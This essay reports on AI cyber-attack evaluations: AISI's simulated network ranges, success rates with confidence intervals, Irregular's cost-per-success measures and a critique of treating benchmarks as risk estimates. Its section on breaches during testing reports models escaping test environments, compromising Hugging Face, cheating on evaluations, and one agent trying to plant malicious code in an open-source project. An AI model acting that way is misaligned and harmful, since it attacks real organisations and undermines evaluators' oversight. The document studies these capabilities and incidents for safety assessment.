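AISI has worked up to tests on simulated networks since 2023. It began by questioning models in chat, then gave agents capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeds 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests only a few skills, and a real attack may require chaining dozens of steps across many machines.

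### Three finished attacks in ten

To test longer attacks, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps. The last step gives it data from a protected database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

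In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI reported 3 of 10 in May. By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before.

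Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. By Wilson's method, which is standard for small samples, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate of about 11 to 60 percent, and 6 in 10 with about 31 to 83 percent. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, chance would split their nine successes at least this unevenly about 37 percent of the time. The rise from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the newer checkpoint is probably better, since it also solved Cooling Tower.

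The success rate also depends on the token budget. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens might succeed more often.

### How far the unfinished attacks got

If only finished attacks are counted, every model that never reaches the end scores zero, so AISI also reports the average number of steps completed. This was 22 for Mythos Preview in April and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, but its average shows that it could already get halfway through.

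However, this average includes both finished and unfinished attempts. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps across its ten attempts, 96 of them in the three it finished. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average. Most of the difference between the two models came from the three finished attempts.

Step counts can also show why an agent failed. Mythos Preview didn't finish Cooling Tower in April because, as AISI saw, it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The test therefore hardly measured its ability to attack industrial equipment.

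As with partial credit for jailbreaks, the steps may differ in difficulty and value. An agent that completes 31 of the 32 steps but never reaches the database scores 97 percent, even though the attacker doesn't have the data. An average of 22 steps is a sign of progress, but it can't be converted into a chance of success without knowing how hard the last ten steps are.

### A harder network

The Last Ones had no active defenders, and agents were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to, but AISI couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, according to *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

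Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It separates its office, management and research systems, encrypts or signs internal traffic, and runs automated protection on its machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI didn't plant a route for the agent to find. The agent started without a password and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

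According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

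| Range | Model | Finished attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

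Some conditions made the attack easier. A mistake in the range's router let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. AISI had switched off one important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. But AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, larger budgets or a person guiding the agent might improve them.

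*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 report by the AI testing company Irregular, reached a more cautious conclusion. GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but it had no success against fully hardened ones. The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy's software, for example, lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and its router gave the agent a head start.

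### Expected cost per success

In Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, the company argues that a low success rate can make an affordable attack look like a remote danger. It proposes also reporting the expected cost per success, the measure of spending that METR discusses, and estimates it as

total cost of all attempts / number of successes.

At a success rate of 30 percent, an attacker pays for an average of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, runs per success. The chance of at least one success in seven independent runs is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92 percent.

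If the 30 percent comes from ten attempts, both figures are rough. At a true rate of 11 percent, the attacker would need about nine runs on average to succeed, and would have only a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once in seven runs. At 60 percent, the attacker would need 1.7 runs on average and would almost always succeed within seven.

In one of Irregular's own tests, a model solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7 percent of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or about $224 per success. In another, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known weakness, it succeeded in 4.16 percent of runs at $40.18 per run, or about $965 per success. Irregular thinks evaluators should treat both challenges as practically solved, since many criminals could afford that.

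An estimate of an attack's cost has to include failed runs, which often cost the most. Successful runs of the network challenge cost only $7.15 on average because the agent stopped when it reached the goal, whereas a failed run could continue to its limit. Counting only the successful runs would underestimate the cost of the attack by a factor of more than 100.

Irregular doesn't give the number of runs behind these figures. A rate of 4.16 percent would fit one success in 24 runs, and with so little data the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 20 percent. At $40.18 per run, the expected cost per success would then be between about $200 and $5,400.

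If no run succeeds, the formula divides by zero. Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluator spent before giving up, since a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. The total also gives a rough lower limit on the cost per success. After n failures in a row, the success rate is below about 3/n at the 95 percent confidence level. If each run costs about the same, the expected cost per success is therefore at least about a third of the money spent, or $3,300 after $10,000 of failures. This limit is more informative than a success rate of zero, but it assumes that an attacker would do no better than the evaluator.

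Cost can also show improvement after success rates reach 100 percent. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Every completed run succeeded, so the expected cost per success is close to the mean cost of a run, which could exceed the median if a few runs were very long.

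These prices have to be compared with the cost of an alternative, such as hiring an expert. If an expert charged $100 an hour, the 20-hour attack on The Last Ones would cost $2,000. An agent that succeeds 30 percent of the time would cost less per success if each run cost less than $600. A criminal who can't find an expert willing to help might find the agent worth using at a much higher price.

The figures for Zero Energy also exclude the cost of getting a model without safeguards and gaining access to a real network. Irregular notes that AI model prices change, so an attack that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and suggests publishing token counts alongside dollar amounts. Smart-card laboratories avoid part of this problem by rating attacks on time, expertise and equipment instead of money.

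### When another attempt is not free

The calculation of 3.3 runs assumes that a failed attempt costs only the price of running the model. Irregular considers this realistic for criminals who can attack many organisations and don't care which ones they get into. It is less realistic for a state agency targeting one particular system, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders, who may strengthen the system or permanently close the route.

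Suppose each run succeeds with probability p, and the defenders notice a failed run with probability d and shut the attacker out for good. However many runs the attacker can afford, the chance of eventually succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success (p) and defenders have a 20 percent chance of noticing each failure (d), the attacker succeeds 68 percent of the time. If p is 1.7 percent, as in Irregular's cryptography challenge, and d stays the same, the attacker succeeds only about 8 percent of the time. The attacker can't make up for a low success rate by spending more on further attempts, because the defenders will probably notice a failure first.

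The ranges provide little evidence about d, because The Last Ones didn't penalise agents for setting off alarms and Zero Energy had no team to respond to them. Irregular tested how well models avoid detection and found almost no change between GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 51 percent, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 52 percent. The score for finding and exploiting weaknesses rose from 85 to 100 percent. The newer model is therefore a larger advance for attackers who don't mind being noticed than for those who need to avoid detection.

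Repetition also helps less when failures share a cause, as with harmful requests that a model always refuses. If an agent can always break into 30 percent of networks and never into the rest, an attacker who fails once against a network will fail there every time. An attacker who tries seven different networks, picked at random from a large number, would still have about a 92 percent chance of getting into at least one.

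AISI's repeated runs all attack the same network, so they can't distinguish these cases. They measure how much an agent's performance varies between runs, but a different company's network might be much easier or harder. Successes can also share a cause. Every run on Zero Energy had the same faulty router, so the 23 successes are not equivalent to breaking into 23 companies.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some share of British companies by themselves. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive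 Capabilities*.

### From capability to risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, object to treating success on such tests as direct evidence of risk. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur, and estimates the damage. The paper argues that a benchmark covers the first part and only some of the second, since it shows whether a model can do something, but not whether attackers will use the model or how much harm they would do.

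One suggestion is to ask whether the model makes attacks cheaper, lets attackers run many at once, reduces the skill needed, or helps attackers avoid defences. The damage then depends on who adopts the model, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many more people it enables to attack.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to obtain passwords or money. Language models write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An industry group did see a sharp fall when a provider of free web addresses closed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails probably wasn't what had limited the criminals. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible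 people reply. If he is right, tests of how convincing the emails are may measure the wrong ability.

This evidence is fairly weak, since reported phishing might have fallen further without language models, and criminals may need more than a year to adopt a new tool. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that adoption may be gradual. An agent that completes a whole attack can also remove several obstacles at once, unlike a tool that writes emails. Their broader point still applies to Zero Energy, where AISI measured neither the demand for such attacks nor the damage they would do. They also ask for economic measures, which the expected cost per success partly provides.

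### Breaches during testing

In 2026, models being tested broke into real organisations. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had left their isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CSIS reports that the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The ITPro article *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* adds that the models reached the company's production database, and that four versions of Claude had breached outside systems in a separate incident.

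OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Meta and Google have each disclosed one escape from a test environment. Irregular ran the evaluation in several of these cases.

AISI compared two ranges using seven models over 122 runs, giving the agents internet access and switching off filters against misuse. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports 19 actions outside the permitted scope. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

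These incidents weaken the objection that success on a range may not carry over to real networks. Hugging Face had real users and security, and nobody had set up its systems as a test for an agent. One such breach shows that models can successfully attack at least some working companies.

Nobody has published how many real systems the agents tried and failed to enter, so the incidents can't be used to calculate a success rate. The agents may also have taken whatever route was open, which is easier than breaking into a target that someone else has chosen. They ran on the developers' own computers, often with safeguards off, so their success can't be used to estimate what an attack would cost a criminal.

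Attacks by people are more relevant to the argument about adoption. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These show that attackers have started to use AI, though "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a translated email to a fully automated break-in, and the attackers might have succeeded without it. The framework estimates risk from the behaviour of people who choose to misuse a model, so it doesn't account for the breaches during testing, which happened without anyone choosing to misuse one.

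Cheating also makes successes harder to count. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. An agent that steals the answer to a challenge reaches the goal without showing the skill the challenge was meant to test, although the theft may show a more worrying skill. Evaluators therefore have to review what the agent did before they count a run as a success.

Internet access makes a range more realistic but also lets an agent attack real systems. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. CSIS argues that after these containment failures, safe tests should not try to reproduce real conditions perfectly. Evaluators will then have to infer part of the real success rate from tests that leave out something important about those conditions.

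### What a leakage measure could add

Information leakage is most useful when a person asks a chat model technical questions and then carries out the attack, a case Lukošiūtė and Swanda studied. An evaluator could estimate how much each answer leaks about, for example, which of several weaknesses a system has. This would add to AISI's evaluation on Zero Energy, which didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

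An evaluator could also measure how much the network leaks to the agent, much as Standaert and colleagues graded a chip separately from its attacker. On Zero Energy, the agent had to recover a stored value derived from an administrator's password. But a worst-case measure would count the password as leaked even if working it out from the exposed data took centuries, just as it would count an RSA private key as leaked by its public key. The success rate directly tests the practical question of whether an agent can find the data and do the calculation in time.

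When an agent carries out the attack itself, the user doesn't have to learn anything. Suppose a user orders an agent to take over a network, and the agent may reply only "done" or "failed". The reply leaks at most 1 bit, yet the user may now control the network. This limit is correct for the reply, but the agent did the damage through the commands it sent to other machines. Counting every possible sequence of commands as an output would make the limit too high to be useful, as with free text.

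Measuring the hazardous knowledge a model holds before the test would also miss part of the danger. AISI reports that the Astra models designed experiments to test hypotheses about the protected services, and built or repaired tools. They learned some of what they needed from the network during the attack, so a developer could not have removed that knowledge from the model beforehand.
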